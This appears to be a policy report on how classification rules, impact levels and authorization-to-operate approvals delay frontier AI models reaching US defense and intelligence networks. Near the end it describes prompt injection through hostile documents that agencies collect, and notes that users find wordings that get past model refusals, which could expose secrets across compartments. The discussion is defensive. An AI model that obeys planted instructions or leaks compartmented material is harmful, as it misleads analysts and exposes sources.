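# Classification barriers to hands-on use of frontier AI models in national security agencies

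## Classified networks and what counts as hands-on use

US defense and intelligence agencies do much of their work on computer networks that are disconnected from the public internet to protect secrets. As a result, when capable chatbots reached the public, starting with OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022, many analysts and officers could try them at home but not at their desks. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date, have since moved onto government networks in stages. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, now aims to give its three million personnel access to leading models "at all classification levels".

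National security agencies buy AI systems, set rules for them and estimate what rival states can do with them. If people judge a technology differently once they have used it, barriers to use may affect those decisions and estimates. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as "use".

### Levels, networks and rooms

Under Executive Order 13526, US officials mark information Confidential if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage". They must be able to identify or describe the damage. All other information is unclassified, but law or policy still requires protection for much of it, such as health records, export-controlled technical data, and law enforcement files. The government calls this material controlled unclassified information.

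A security clearance does not give someone access to every file at its level. Sensitive compartmented information, usually intelligence that could reveal how an agency got it, goes only to people the agency has admitted to the relevant compartment. Special access programs, which often cover weapons and operations, add their own rules on access and safekeeping to the standard ones for Secret or Top Secret material. Some of these programs run on separate systems, so people working in them may be unable to use a tool that is available on the main network.

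Three networks carry most of the traffic. NIPRNet is for unclassified work and connects to the internet through guarded gateways. SIPRNet carries information up to Secret. JWICS carries Top Secret and compartmented material. It was originally meant to serve the intelligence agencies, according to the Department of War's *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh*. One person may need all three networks and may have a separate computer for each.

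SIPRNet and JWICS are "air-gapped" in the sense that neither connects to the public internet, so a user at a JWICS terminal cannot open a commercial website. They are not completely separate from other networks, however. Special devices encrypt their traffic so that it can share cables with other traffic, and approved systems can pass selected files from one network to another.

That person cannot use a personal phone either. People handle compartmented material in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, a room or building that meets standards against eavesdropping and intrusion. Staff leave personal phones, laptops and smartwatches outside. An officer in an ordinary office with an unclassified computer and a phone faced a much weaker barrier to using frontier models than an analyst who spent nine hours a day in a SCIF. Any claim about what "the Pentagon" or "the intelligence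 community" could use has to account for that difference.

### Why a chatbot is harder to bring inside

An agency can install a word processor on a closed network and let staff type anything into it. With a commercial chatbot, the model normally runs on specialized chips in a company's data center. The program on the user's screen sends every question and attached document there, then displays the answer it receives.

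In classified work, a question often reveals as much as a document. If an analyst asks why a certain brigade would move its fuel trucks north in March, the question itself reveals that the United States has noticed the trucks. Typing it into a public chatbot would be spillage, the appearance of classified or controlled information on a system not approved for it. The government would depend on the company to clean up the spillage because it does not control where the company stores the text.

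The alternative is to move a copy of the model inside the air gap. Users' questions then stay within the government's perimeter, but the agency, or a cloud company working for it, has to supply the chips and staff to run the model there. It needs enough chips to meet peak demand, because it cannot borrow spare capacity from the public cloud. Its staff must also be legally allowed to work there. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the Pentagon's cloud security requirements. Its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) limits cloud providers' personnel with access to sensitive and secret data to US citizens, US nationals and other "U.S. persons". The guide also calls for the government to hold the encryption keys for stored data. If data spills, officials can then make it unreadable by destroying the key, without needing the provider's help.

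A less obvious difficulty is keeping the model up to date. A company can change a public model overnight, but the copy on a classified network stays the same until someone brings in a new version and the responsible official accepts it under the network's authorization to operate, the signed decision that lets a system run there. The release lag is the time between a model's public release and its approved availability on a given network. The classified copy also cannot search the live web, and the company cannot monitor it for faults in the usual way.

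Sensitive unclassified work can use an arrangement between these two. The model runs in a part of a commercial data center that the provider has set aside and the Pentagon has approved, and traffic reaches it through a Pentagon-run access point. Users' questions still leave the building, but they are handled separately from the general public's.

### Impact levels, and what "IL7" means

The Pentagon assigns cloud services an impact level (IL) according to the data they may hold. The level reflects both the type of information and the harm that would follow if someone disclosed it, altered it or made it unavailable. There were once six levels. DISA's *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2015) merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4 but kept the old numbers, leaving levels 2, 4, 5 and 6.

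| Level | Data the service may hold | How users reach it |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and other unclassified data without special controls | The provider's ordinary internet connection |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | A Pentagon-run access point |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection; unclassified national security systems | A Pentagon-run access point |
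| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | A cloud that stands alone or connects to Secret networks |

The table omits IL7 because DISA's scale does not include it. In May 2026, however, the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities* listed eight companies that were to supply AI for "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments". The department did not define IL7, and reporters described it differently. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, wrote that both levels handle information up to Secret. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) says IL7 supports "highly restricted data", a phrase too vague to identify a classification level. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a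 semi-official term for the most highly classified systems".

The agreements reach analysts on JWICS, rather than stopping at SIPRNet, only if IL7 means Top Secret. Breaking Defense is almost certainly right that it does. IL6 already covers information up to Secret, so a seventh level with the same ceiling would have no obvious purpose. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, also told Federal News Network that GenAI.mil, the department's portal to commercial models, would expand from IL5 to IL6 and IL7. The outlet reported this as a plan to offer models at all classification levels, which suggests that IL7 is Top Secret, since IL5 is unclassified and IL6 is Secret.

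The confusion goes back years. In 2015, DISA left data above Secret to other policies. It then deleted a section called "Beyond Level 6", on cloud services for such data, "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016). Its 2025 guide still excludes missions above Secret. Vendors follow the same division. Microsoft lists an IL6 approval for its Secret cloud, while its Top Secret cloud is authorized under a separate intelligence community directive and has no impact level. Google Cloud likewise advertises IL5, IL6 and "Top Secret" accreditations. In September 2026, months after the announcement, DISA invited bids for a cloud contract that covers work up to the Top Secret compartmented level. GovConWire's *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability UCM Core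 IDIQ* lists the contract's impact levels as 2, 4, 5 and 6.

IL7 is shorthand with no published standard. Nobody has publicly settled whether a model at "IL7" may handle data from every compartment, or from any special access program. Those probably need separate decisions.

### Degrees of contact with a model

An official can meet a frontier model in several ways, and they teach different things.

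Hands-on use means giving a model one's own questions or tasks and seeing its answers, including the bad ones a presentation would leave out. Briefings and demonstrations don't count. A briefing gives an official the least contact with the model, because someone else who has used it or read about it reports what it can do. A demonstration is better because the official sees real output, but another person has chosen the questions, usually ones the model answers well. A sceptic's demonstration can also mislead, by making the model look worse than it is.

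Private use at home counts as hands-on use. Officials get the same model and features as any other member of the public and can use them for as long as they like, but they cannot try the model on their classified work. An intelligence analyst may learn at home that a model writes good Python and sometimes invents footnotes, and still not know whether it could find the one unusual report in a stack of classified cables.

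A restricted government version, by contrast, may accept real work material, up to the classification level its network allows, but its model may be old and its features few. The Army's CamoGPT can process secret information on SIPRNet but cannot reach the web, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, from SOAA, a special operations veterans' and advocacy group. Government versions also take time to arrive. On February 9, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the Pentagon's unclassified portal. Staff got it on August 31, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described as months of security testing.

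Officials have the fullest hands-on use when they can work with a current model on their own network with the features the public has, including web search where the network permits it, file uploads, tools that write and run code, and agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks. The capability gap is the difference between this and what officials have at work. It has two parts, models and features, and an agency can close one without closing the other. An analyst may get more value from last year's model with good access to their files than from this year's model without it.

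The second of these is better than the first, but how the rest rank depends on what the official is trying to judge. An official who wants to know how fast AI is advancing may learn more from a month of evenings with the newest public model than from a year with an outdated one at the office. But an official deciding whether to trust a tool with the office's own work can at least try the outdated model on the relevant material.

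### One analyst's day in 2023

A hypothetical analyst at an intelligence agency in the autumn of 2023 tracks a foreign army's fuel supply. Over breakfast, she asks GPT-4, then OpenAI's best public model, to help with her son's chemistry homework, and it does this well. She has considered asking it how armies keep diesel from gelling in the cold, but decided against it because a series of such questions from one account could reveal what she works on.

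An analyst locks up her phone at eight and enters a secure facility (SCIF). About forty reports in two languages have arrived overnight on JWICS, a top-secret network, and two of them disagree about whether a depot is full. She has seen GPT-4 sort through newspaper articles for contradictions, but her network has no such model, so she does it by hand, which takes until lunch.

Suppose an agency employee has a classified computer and an unclassified one in the same room. Whether she can open ChatGPT on the unclassified computer depends on her agency's rules, which can change from month to month. If she can, she may ask it about published articles, but she may not type in anything from the classified computer, including the problem she is working on.

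After lunch a colleague briefs the office on language models, with a slide on their tendency to make up facts. Then a contractor demonstrates a summarizing tool on public news stories. She asks how well it would handle her forty reports. The contractor has no access to them but says it should do fine.

That evening at home, she invents a country, an army and six contradictory reports about a depot, and gives them to GPT-4. It finds the contradiction but also adds a railway line that was in none of the reports. She learns more from this toy exercise than from anything else she did that day.

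She could get a briefing, see a demonstration or use a model privately, but she had no access to a restricted version or a current model for her classified work. Her position was common, though a few military units and agencies were already running pilots on government systems, and a nearby colleague might have had a limited tool to try.

Her day also shows what evidence would be needed to say that classification kept officials ignorant of AI. The first requirement is evidence of how much the barriers limited use, which can't be inferred from the rules alone because people had phones and free evenings, and some had access to pilot programs. The second is evidence of how far the barriers have fallen since. Announcements are weak evidence of this. When the Pentagon published its agreements for IL6 and IL7, it gave no date on which anyone could use the models, as Breaking Defense noted. The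 hardest question is whether using AI changes people's judgment of it at all. People who already think well of AI tend to try it first, so if a survey shows that users are more impressed than non-users, the difference may only reflect who signed up early.

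## What the rules require before a model can run on a classified network

Before software can run on a US government network, an authorizing official, usually a general or a senior civilian, has to accept the risk by signing an authorization to operate (ATO). A commercial model needs several approvals from different organizations to run on a top-secret network, and a later change to the model can require some of those approvals again.

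The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its systems and data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote the procedure that agencies follow and keeps a catalog of more than 1,000 security controls. These include technical measures, such as encrypting stored files, and recurring staff tasks, such as checking who still has access. Several hundred of the controls apply to most military and intelligence systems, according to *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Carroll, 2026).

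### One model's route to JWICS

Take a hypothetical company whose chatbot runs in a commercial data center, and an intelligence agency that wants the chatbot on JWICS.

The company would normally begin with the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration runs so that agencies can share one security check of a cloud service. *Cloud Security* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, lays out the steps. The company finds an agency willing to sponsor it and hires an accredited outside assessor. It writes a security plan, the assessor tests the service and reports the results, and the company lists the weaknesses it still has to fix. An official at the sponsoring agency signs an authorization to operate (ATO). FedRAMP's staff then review these documents and list the service as authorized. Other agencies can reuse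 the documents, though each still issues its own ATO.

Companies could also apply for approval from a joint board of the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration. Congress created a replacement for the board in 2022, but the old route was still operating during GAO's audit in 2023. The joint board's approvals have since been renamed, and AWS, Amazon's cloud company, lists the one it received as a "FedRAMP Certification".

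FedRAMP covers only unclassified services, and most unclassified defense work requires more than FedRAMP. DISA adds its own requirements and issues a "provisional authorization" for a given impact level. Under DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), a FedRAMP "moderate" authorization is enough for IL2. IL5 and IL6 start from the stricter "high" grade and add controls for national security systems, and IL6 also adds controls for classified data.

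According to DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024), a slide briefing, a defense organization must sponsor the service for review and lend at least two analysts. DISA checks the paperwork and holds a kick-off meeting. The outside assessor tests the service, and a joint team from DISA and the sponsor goes through the evidence with the company, which fixes problems and resubmits. A departmental security group then comments, and DISA's authorizing official signs the provisional authorization. A separate DISA office approves the connection to the network. The provisional authorization expires on a set date, and to keep it the company must fix weaknesses by set deadlines and pass an assessment every year.

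A provisional authorization covers one service, not a whole company. If a chatbot's developer rents space in a cloud that already has an authorization, the developer inherits the host's evidence on things like buildings and network defenses, but DISA still requires a separate assessment and authorization for the chatbot.

A company that has never done classified work must win a contract for it before it can get IL6 authorization. DISA cannot grant the authorization until another Pentagon agency has cleared the facilities that house the service, and that agency cannot clear them until the company has a classified contract. The company also has to run the service on dedicated equipment, separate from the rest of its infrastructure. These requirements are probably one reason model developers have tended to reach classified networks through the big cloud companies, which already have cleared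 sites.

DISA's guide does not apply above Secret. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the intelligence agencies, and its Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503) governs systems that handle sensitive compartmented information. The current version, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, signed in October 2024, lets the head of each agency name authorizing officials to approve systems. The agency's chief information officer normally fills this role. The authorizing official appoints a security assessor, who tests the system and may not also approve it. Deputies can approve less sensitive systems, but never one whose breach could do severe or catastrophic harm. For services that all the agencies share, the intelligence community's own chief information officer gives the approval or delegates the decision to the agency providing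 the service.

The directive does not require FedRAMP authorization or an impact level first. Evidence from those reviews helps, because ODNI tells agencies to use outside assessments that meet comparable standards. But an authorizing official has to approve each system separately at each classification level and in each environment, so running the same model on unclassified, secret and top-secret networks requires three approvals.

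The agency that wants the chatbot also needs an ATO for its own use of it, which covers the chatbot's connection to the agency's files, the user accounts, and the agency's procedures. Below Top Secret, the official who signs the ATO relies on DISA's provisional authorization for the service's risks and judges the mission's risks separately. At an intelligence agency, the agency's own official signs under ICD 503. If the agency runs the model itself, a single decision may approve both the service and its use.

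Carroll explains that neither an approved cloud nor another program's ATO covers a program, though program managers often assume otherwise, because the official also approves the people and procedures around the software. The same software currently needs a separate ATO for a different mission. A military system that holds compartmented intelligence may need one ATO from the Pentagon and another from the intelligence side.

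| Approval | Who signs | What reviewers examine | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | The sponsoring agency's authorizing official; FedRAMP's staff then list the service | Standard cloud security controls | An unclassified cloud service |
| Provisional authorization | DISA's authorizing official | FedRAMP evidence, defense controls, the provider's staff and network connections | One service, up to a stated impact level |
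| ICD 503 authorization | An intelligence agency's authorizing official, or the community's chief information officer for shared services | Security and privacy controls | One system, at one classification level, in one environment |
| The user's own ATO | The using agency's authorizing official | Risks inherited from the service, plus the agency's settings and procedures | One mission's use of the model |

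These reviews cover security and, for intelligence systems, privacy. Assessors check who can log in, where the data goes and how quickly the company repairs flaws. A model could pass all four reviews and still produce made-up citations. Testing how well a model does its job is separate, and the standards for testing AI this way are recent. Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models and write standards for their performance.

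### When the model, its tools or its host changes

An ATO describes a system as it stood on a particular day. DISA wants 30 days' notice before a cloud provider makes a "significant" change. After the change, an outside assessor retests the affected service and writes a new report. If the provider makes an unapproved change that affects risk, DISA's official can revoke the authorization.

Much then depends on what counts as a "significant" change. DISA applies the word to changes likely to affect a system's security, and FedRAMP applies it to changes in the scope of the approval or the boundary of the system. Neither definition makes clear whether replacing one version of a model with the next qualifies. One official could reasonably treat the new version as a routine update, since the servers, encryption keys and staff may all stay the same, while another could reasonably call it a new system,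 since the part that reads the documents and writes the answers is different.

Giving a chatbot new tools is hard to describe as a minor change. If the old version could only produce text and the new one can run code or search the agency's files, data can travel along routes that nobody has assessed.

Assessors have to repeat the most work when a model moves to a new host. An authorization for a company's commercial service does not cover a separate copy on government premises. Assessors can reuse some of the evidence, but they must assess the new equipment and location. Intelligence agencies that accept a system from elsewhere are supposed to test whatever is configured differently in its new setting. According to Courtney, Army approval for the main office network does not extend to disconnected devices in the field, so each setting needs its own assessment. Even the sale of a hosting company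 triggers a review, and DISA asks for six months' notice.

Agencies designed this process for software that changes in modest steps. It suits frontier models badly because an approval package can go out of date while it waits for a signature, and because the controls cover little about the model itself, which is what has changed. In a scenario Carroll builds from practitioners' experience, an assessor asks for evidence about an AI system that its engineers cannot produce, because the usual documents make no sense for a model, and the two sides spend weeks translating between each other's terms. Officials may therefore repeat hundreds of checks on servers that haven't changed or, because the server diagram is the same, approve a model that behaves quite differently.

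Suppose approval takes nine months, the company releases a new model every three months, and the agency applies on release day. Model 1, released in January, would reach users in October, on the day the company releases model 4, so those users would start three releases behind.

The gap after that depends on how many reviews the agency can staff. If it submits every release, it will always have three reviews running, and the gap will stay at three models. That would be a heavy load for authorizing officials who, by Carroll's account, may have hundreds of systems and a handful of staff. If the agency can manage only one review at a time, it starts on model 4 in October and finishes the following July. Just before it finishes, its users still have model 1 while the public has model 6, a gap of five. When model 4 arrives, the gap returns to three, because model 7 comes out the same day.

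If approval took one month, roughly the Pentagon's 30-day target, users would have the newest model for two months in every three. These estimates assume that each release needs a full approval. If the official accepts new versions as routine updates, a nine-month process delays only the first version. The definition of a significant change may therefore matter more to users than the length of the review.

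### How long approvals take and what they cost

Nine months is an assumption, and no audited figure is available to replace it. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data on ATO timelines and found none for the whole process or any stage of it. No public figures exist for classified systems in particular.

Estimates of how long approval takes differ partly because people start counting at different points. Program managers count from the contract award, authorizing officials from the day a complete package arrives, and contractors from the day they get clear requirements. The same approval can therefore be counted as taking 90 days or two years.

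The available estimates are rough. Courtney says that ATOs in all three military departments routinely take three to six months or longer. Carroll reports a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects across several federal organizations, which found timelines of up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to an official's online portal. A maximum from 20 projects at one firm can't establish a typical timeline. The finding about credentials and portal access is more useful because it suggests that much of the delay is unrelated to testing.

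Carroll's interviews also suggest that the early stages take up a disproportionate share of the time for a company seeking its first ATO. The company must find an official with the right authority and room in the queue, then learn what that official wants. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, with different forms and expectations. At least one program at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, faced an official's backlog of more than a year. Carroll writes that intelligence agencies can be quicker because they tend to have flatter structures and a single process.

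The rules set a few minimum times. For example, if a cloud company wants the National Security Agency to evaluate its system for managing encryption keys, DISA allows at least three months for that step.

Auditors have more data on cost, but only for FedRAMP. GAO sent questionnaires to six civilian agencies and 13 cloud companies about authorizations they pursued from 2020 through 2022. Five agencies gave cost estimates for 59 services they sponsored. Nearly all the estimates were between $69,000 and $400,000 per service, with a few as low as $12,000 and one at $706,000. Eight companies reported spending between $300,000 and $3.7 million.

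These figures are estimates, because neither side had fully tracked its spending, and they don't all measure the same thing. One company's figure of about $367,000 included only the outside assessor's fee, while another's $3 million also included staff, contractors and upgrades to meet federal requirements. The audit gives no costs for defense or classified approvals, which add dedicated equipment and cleared facilities. A large AI company can easily afford the sums GAO found, but a small one may not be able to, and may also have trouble finding a sponsor, a difficulty companies reported to GAO.

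### What each reform removes

Officials have been trying to shorten this process for more than a decade. The oldest remedy is reciprocity, in which one agency accepts another's security assessment instead of repeating it. The intelligence agencies adopted it as policy in 2008. In the current directive, ODNI tells them to accept each other's assessments "to the maximum extent practical" and to do further testing only if the receiving agency's authorizing official thinks it necessary.

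That exception leaves the decision with the person who will take the blame for a breach. An agency that objects can take the matter to the community's chief information officer, who mediates and, if that fails, makes recommendations to the head of the agency. An agency that accepts another's assessment also gains no right to the other agency's data, so an approved model may still have little data to work with.

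Carroll found that reciprocity in the military often turns into "replication with extra steps". Officials ask for different controls in different formats. They cannot search one another's files, so they may not know that a reusable assessment exists, and if they find one, they need permission to read it. They also have little incentive to trust it, because asking for more documents only causes a delay, while accepting a colleague's work could get them into trouble if there is a breach.

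Continuous authorization lets a team release software updates without seeking approval for each one, because officials have already approved how the team builds and tests its software. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, began using it in 2018, and the Pentagon published department-wide criteria in 2024. It does not speed up the first review, and it works best when the government can watch the software being built. A commercial model is trained inside the company, so an official would have to rely on tests of the finished model instead.

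Several newer programs aim to reduce the paperwork. FedRAMP 20x replaces much of the written evidence with machine-readable records that software can check, and since August 2025 it has prioritized AI assistants for general use by federal workers. It applies only to unclassified services, so it can shorten only the first stage of the route to JWICS. The Pentagon announced its Software Fast Track in May 2025 to speed up approvals by relying more on outside assessments and on vendors' lists of the components in their software. That September it published a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which emphasizes automated monitoring and a smaller set of critical controls over long checklists. Carroll considers the construct the broadest reform so far and thinks it will help most with cloud software that fits the Pentagon's existing platforms. The construct is too new for anyone to have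 measured its effect.

Congress tried to change authorizing officials' incentives in section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The section requires the Pentagon to set deadlines for ATO decisions, let programs appeal when approvals stall, make officials justify delays in writing, and report to Congress twice a year. It does not bind the intelligence agencies' authorizing officials.

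In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War listed ATOs, testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. It told its research and engineering chief to set up a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not found in statute. It also told its AI office to use its authority for "rapid ATO reciprocity".

Much of what a company must do to reach IL6 is set by department policy, so the board could in principle waive a good deal of it. It cannot waive FISMA or the AI security rules that Congress wrote into the same 2026 act. It presumably can't waive ICD 503 either, because that directive belongs to the Director of National Intelligence. The Pentagon's strongest reform may therefore not help analysts who work on JWICS.

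### Delay as a risk, and haste as one

In the speech that introduced the board, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said barriers such as ATOs and testing "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The argument for this is serious, because old software can be dangerous too. A former intelligence officer whom Carroll quotes believed civilians had died because of faulty software while fixes for known problems awaited an ATO. An AWS employee told Carroll that long approvals delay more secure designs from reaching the company's secret and top-secret clouds. If such delays are common, the slow security process is making classified systems less secure.

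Security testers can answer that the present process already approves systems it should not. In February 2023 the DoD Inspector General examined five cloud systems and recommended that the military departments have their officials re-evaluate the authorizations to operate (ATOs) of all five. The auditors also wanted cloud companies to fix every vulnerability or document why the remaining risk was low. Five systems are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that an official's signature is weak evidence that a system is secure. According to Carroll, programs also shop around for an available authorizing official, and the search can lead them to the officials who require the least.

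The testers' case is stronger for AI because there is less agreement on what makes a good test. Courtney points out that the military services have no joint standard for how much evidence is enough. The Navy doesn't even have to read the Air Force's test results for a maintenance model it wants to adapt. Congress has listed threats that older checklists weren't written for, including tampered models and documents with hidden instructions that make a model misbehave. If a model's first reviewers missed such a flaw, fast reciprocity would spread the model to every agency that trusted them.

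The two sides are largely talking about different parts of the process. Reformers have good evidence against the months spent finding an official, getting into a portal and reformatting documents, and cutting that work would reduce security very little. The testers are defending the examination of the system itself, which the same evidence suggests is often too shallow. A sensible reform would move effort from the administrative work to the examination. Along these lines, Carroll proposes publishing the critical controls, presuming that a system with one valid ATO is good enough elsewhere, and having AI agents attack it continuously to find weaknesses. The Barrier Removal Board is not required to make this distinction and can waive either a pointless form or a useful test. Courtney criticizes the board for acting case by case, after a project is already stuck, when a standing route for approving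 models would prevent the problem.

The documents establish what officials had to approve before anyone could use a model at work, but not what people did in practice. The White House budget office has required agencies to use FedRAMP since 2011, yet GAO reports that in late 2022, nine of the 23 civilian agencies that supplied data said they were using cloud services without it. Carroll describes program managers with an urgent update who must choose between waiting months for a review and installing it now, to "ask for forgiveness later". Even when an official signed on time, the file records only permission to run the tool, not whether an analyst ever used it.

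## Incidents and security reviews: the case for keeping commercial chatbots out

On September 29, 2023, the US Space Force told its members to stop putting government data into web-based generative AI tools without specific approval, according to a memo seen by Bloomberg and reported in Stars and Stripes (2023). Lisa Costa, the service's chief technology and innovation officer, thought AI would transform the workforce but had concerns about "cybersecurity, data handling and procurement requirements", according to Akin Gump's *US Space Force Temporarily Bans Artificial Intelligence (AI) Usage* (2023). New guidance was due within 30 days, but *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024) found the pause still in force in mid-2024.

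The Navy was nearly as strict. Its acting chief information officer wrote that giving sensitive information to commercial models "poses a unique security risk", and the Navy advised against using them for operations until it had worked out and approved the security requirements. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, objected to the quality of the models, which encryption could not fix. She said most of them weren't "technically mature enough" to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The Air Force, by contrast, put its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, on some unclassified systems. Outside the military, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was still blocking ChatGPT for most of its employees in mid-2025.

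For unclassified military work, GenAI.mil has largely superseded these orders. When the portal opened in December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone in the department to "login, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately" (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). The portal began with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The concern about data handling still applies to the public versions. A Space Force officer who pastes a controlled document into the ordinary ChatGPT website still causes spillage, as in 2023.

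### What a prompt gives away

When a user sends text to a public chatbot, the company may store it temporarily where its staff can see it, or use it to train later models. The company can delete a stored file on request, but it has no simple way to remove a document from a model trained on it. Text can also leak by accident. In August 2025 the BBC reported that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had appeared in Google's search results, and Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, later raised the episode with Hegseth.

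The best-known government case occurred at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defense of civilian federal networks. Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director, asked for special permission to use ChatGPT soon after he arrived in May 2025. That summer he uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version, according to Politico's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (January 2026). Four officials told Politico that none of the files were classified. CISA described his access as "short-term and limited", and the Department of Homeland Security internally reviewed what the uploads might have exposed.

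Charles Grassley (2026), chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on February 5 asking for the uploaded files, the review's findings and the reason for the exemption. He also asked whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the documents. His questions suggest Congress knew little beyond what the press had reported.

The case is modest evidence of harm, since nobody has shown that an outsider read the files. It is more useful as evidence about rules, because the block worked for the rest of the staff and the leak came through an exception. Exceptions tend to go to senior people, who also see the most sensitive documents. But the same facts support giving everyone an approved tool, since Gottumukkala would then have had less reason to ask for an exception.

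An air-gapped copy of a model prevents this kind of spillage because nothing a user types reaches the vendor, but smaller spills can still happen inside the government. If someone retypes a Top Secret paragraph into a model approved only for Secret, security staff have to find and erase every copy the system stored.

A leak is harder to spot when no single question contains a secret. Suppose an official asks a chatbot on Monday how deep the water is at a foreign port, on Tuesday what its cranes can lift, and on Thursday who owns a shipping company that calls there. A student could ask any of these questions, but together, from one account, they show that someone in Washington is interested in what that company is unloading. US rules cover this problem under "classification by combination", in which separate unclassified facts become classified once someone puts them together. Caballero and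 Jenkins report that Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up in August 2023 to find low-risk uses for generative AI, was studying how language models affect it.

An outsider who gets into a chatbot account can easily combine a person's questions, because the account keeps them in order and in full sentences, often with the reason for asking. Ordinary search systems carry a similar risk. In November 2026, news reports said hackers had breached an unclassified system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyze public information. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) quotes a source who said the exposure was limited and touched nothing classified. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress replied that a hacker who sees what analysts search for gets "a solid look at U.S. intelligence priorities and blind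 spots". He was explaining why such a system is worth attacking, and nobody has reported that these intruders read the searches.

Moving the model behind an air gap hides the pattern of analysts' queries from the vendor and from most hackers. But it also creates a single log of what every analyst has asked, which would be valuable to a spy with a clearance. The air gap also does not stop the model from combining facts. If a model draws on twenty Secret reports and works out something that should be Top Secret, the answer appears on a Secret network, and no one has yet decided how to mark it.

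### Hostile text and changing models

A language model receives the user's request and any attached document as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from material to work on. Someone who expects a model to read a document can therefore plant instructions in it, such as a line telling the model to leave a certain military unit out of its summary. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Caballero and Jenkins write that it matters far more when the model has access to classified information.

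An air gap does little to reduce this risk. Intelligence agencies deliberately collect documents from hostile governments and load them onto their most secret networks, so an adversary can reach a model there by writing a document that an agency will want to collect. The air gap does make theft harder, because a tricked model that gathers secrets has nowhere obvious to send them. But a misleading summary does harm if an analyst believes it, even if nothing leaves the network. The usual precautions are to limit what the model can do without a person's approval and to have analysts check important claims against the original reports, which uses up some of the time the model saved.

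Vendor updates pose a different kind of risk. When a company updates its public model, an office that tested the old version may not notice that the new one handles Arabic dates differently. The air gap helps a good deal because the office keeps the version it tested until officials accept another, but it also makes the office wait longer for new releases.

Nothing technical stops a supplier from leaving, or the government from dropping it. In September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Officials say having eight suppliers for classified networks will prevent "vendor lock" (dependence on a single company). More suppliers do make a sudden loss less serious, but an office that loses its model must still test the replacement on its own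 work, and prompts and procedures that suited the old model may not suit the new one.

### One model, many clearances

Secret work depends on need-to-know, the rule that even a cleared person sees only what their job requires. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, gave German the example of an analyst who covers Iraq and has no need to read reports from spies about Chinese weapons. If every analyst shares an assistant that has absorbed all the agency's files, that analyst could ask it for the names of the agency's sources in Asia. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Raymond said. Even an innocent question could reveal a source's name to an analyst who has no need to know it.

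Whether a model can reveal secrets to an analyst who isn't cleared for them depends on how the secrets reach the model. In a retrieval system, the model is never trained on secrets. When an analyst asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf, software searches a library that holds only files the analyst may read, then gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The model writes its answer from those passages, and many such systems then erase the exchange. Access is restricted before the model receives anything, so if the analyst may not read files on China, a question about China retrieves none.

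In training, by contrast, the developer runs the files through the model and adjusts billions of its internal numbers until it predicts the text better. What the model learned from any one file is then spread across those numbers, so the agency cannot hide that file from the Iraq analyst while showing it to a colleague on the China desk. The developer can teach the model to refuse certain questions, but users have often found wordings that get around such refusals. Models reproduce some of their training text word for word and lose the details of much of the rest, so German goes too far in writing that the right prompting could spill the contents of any file the model saw in training. Security officers still have a problem, because nobody can say in advance which secrets a user could draw out.

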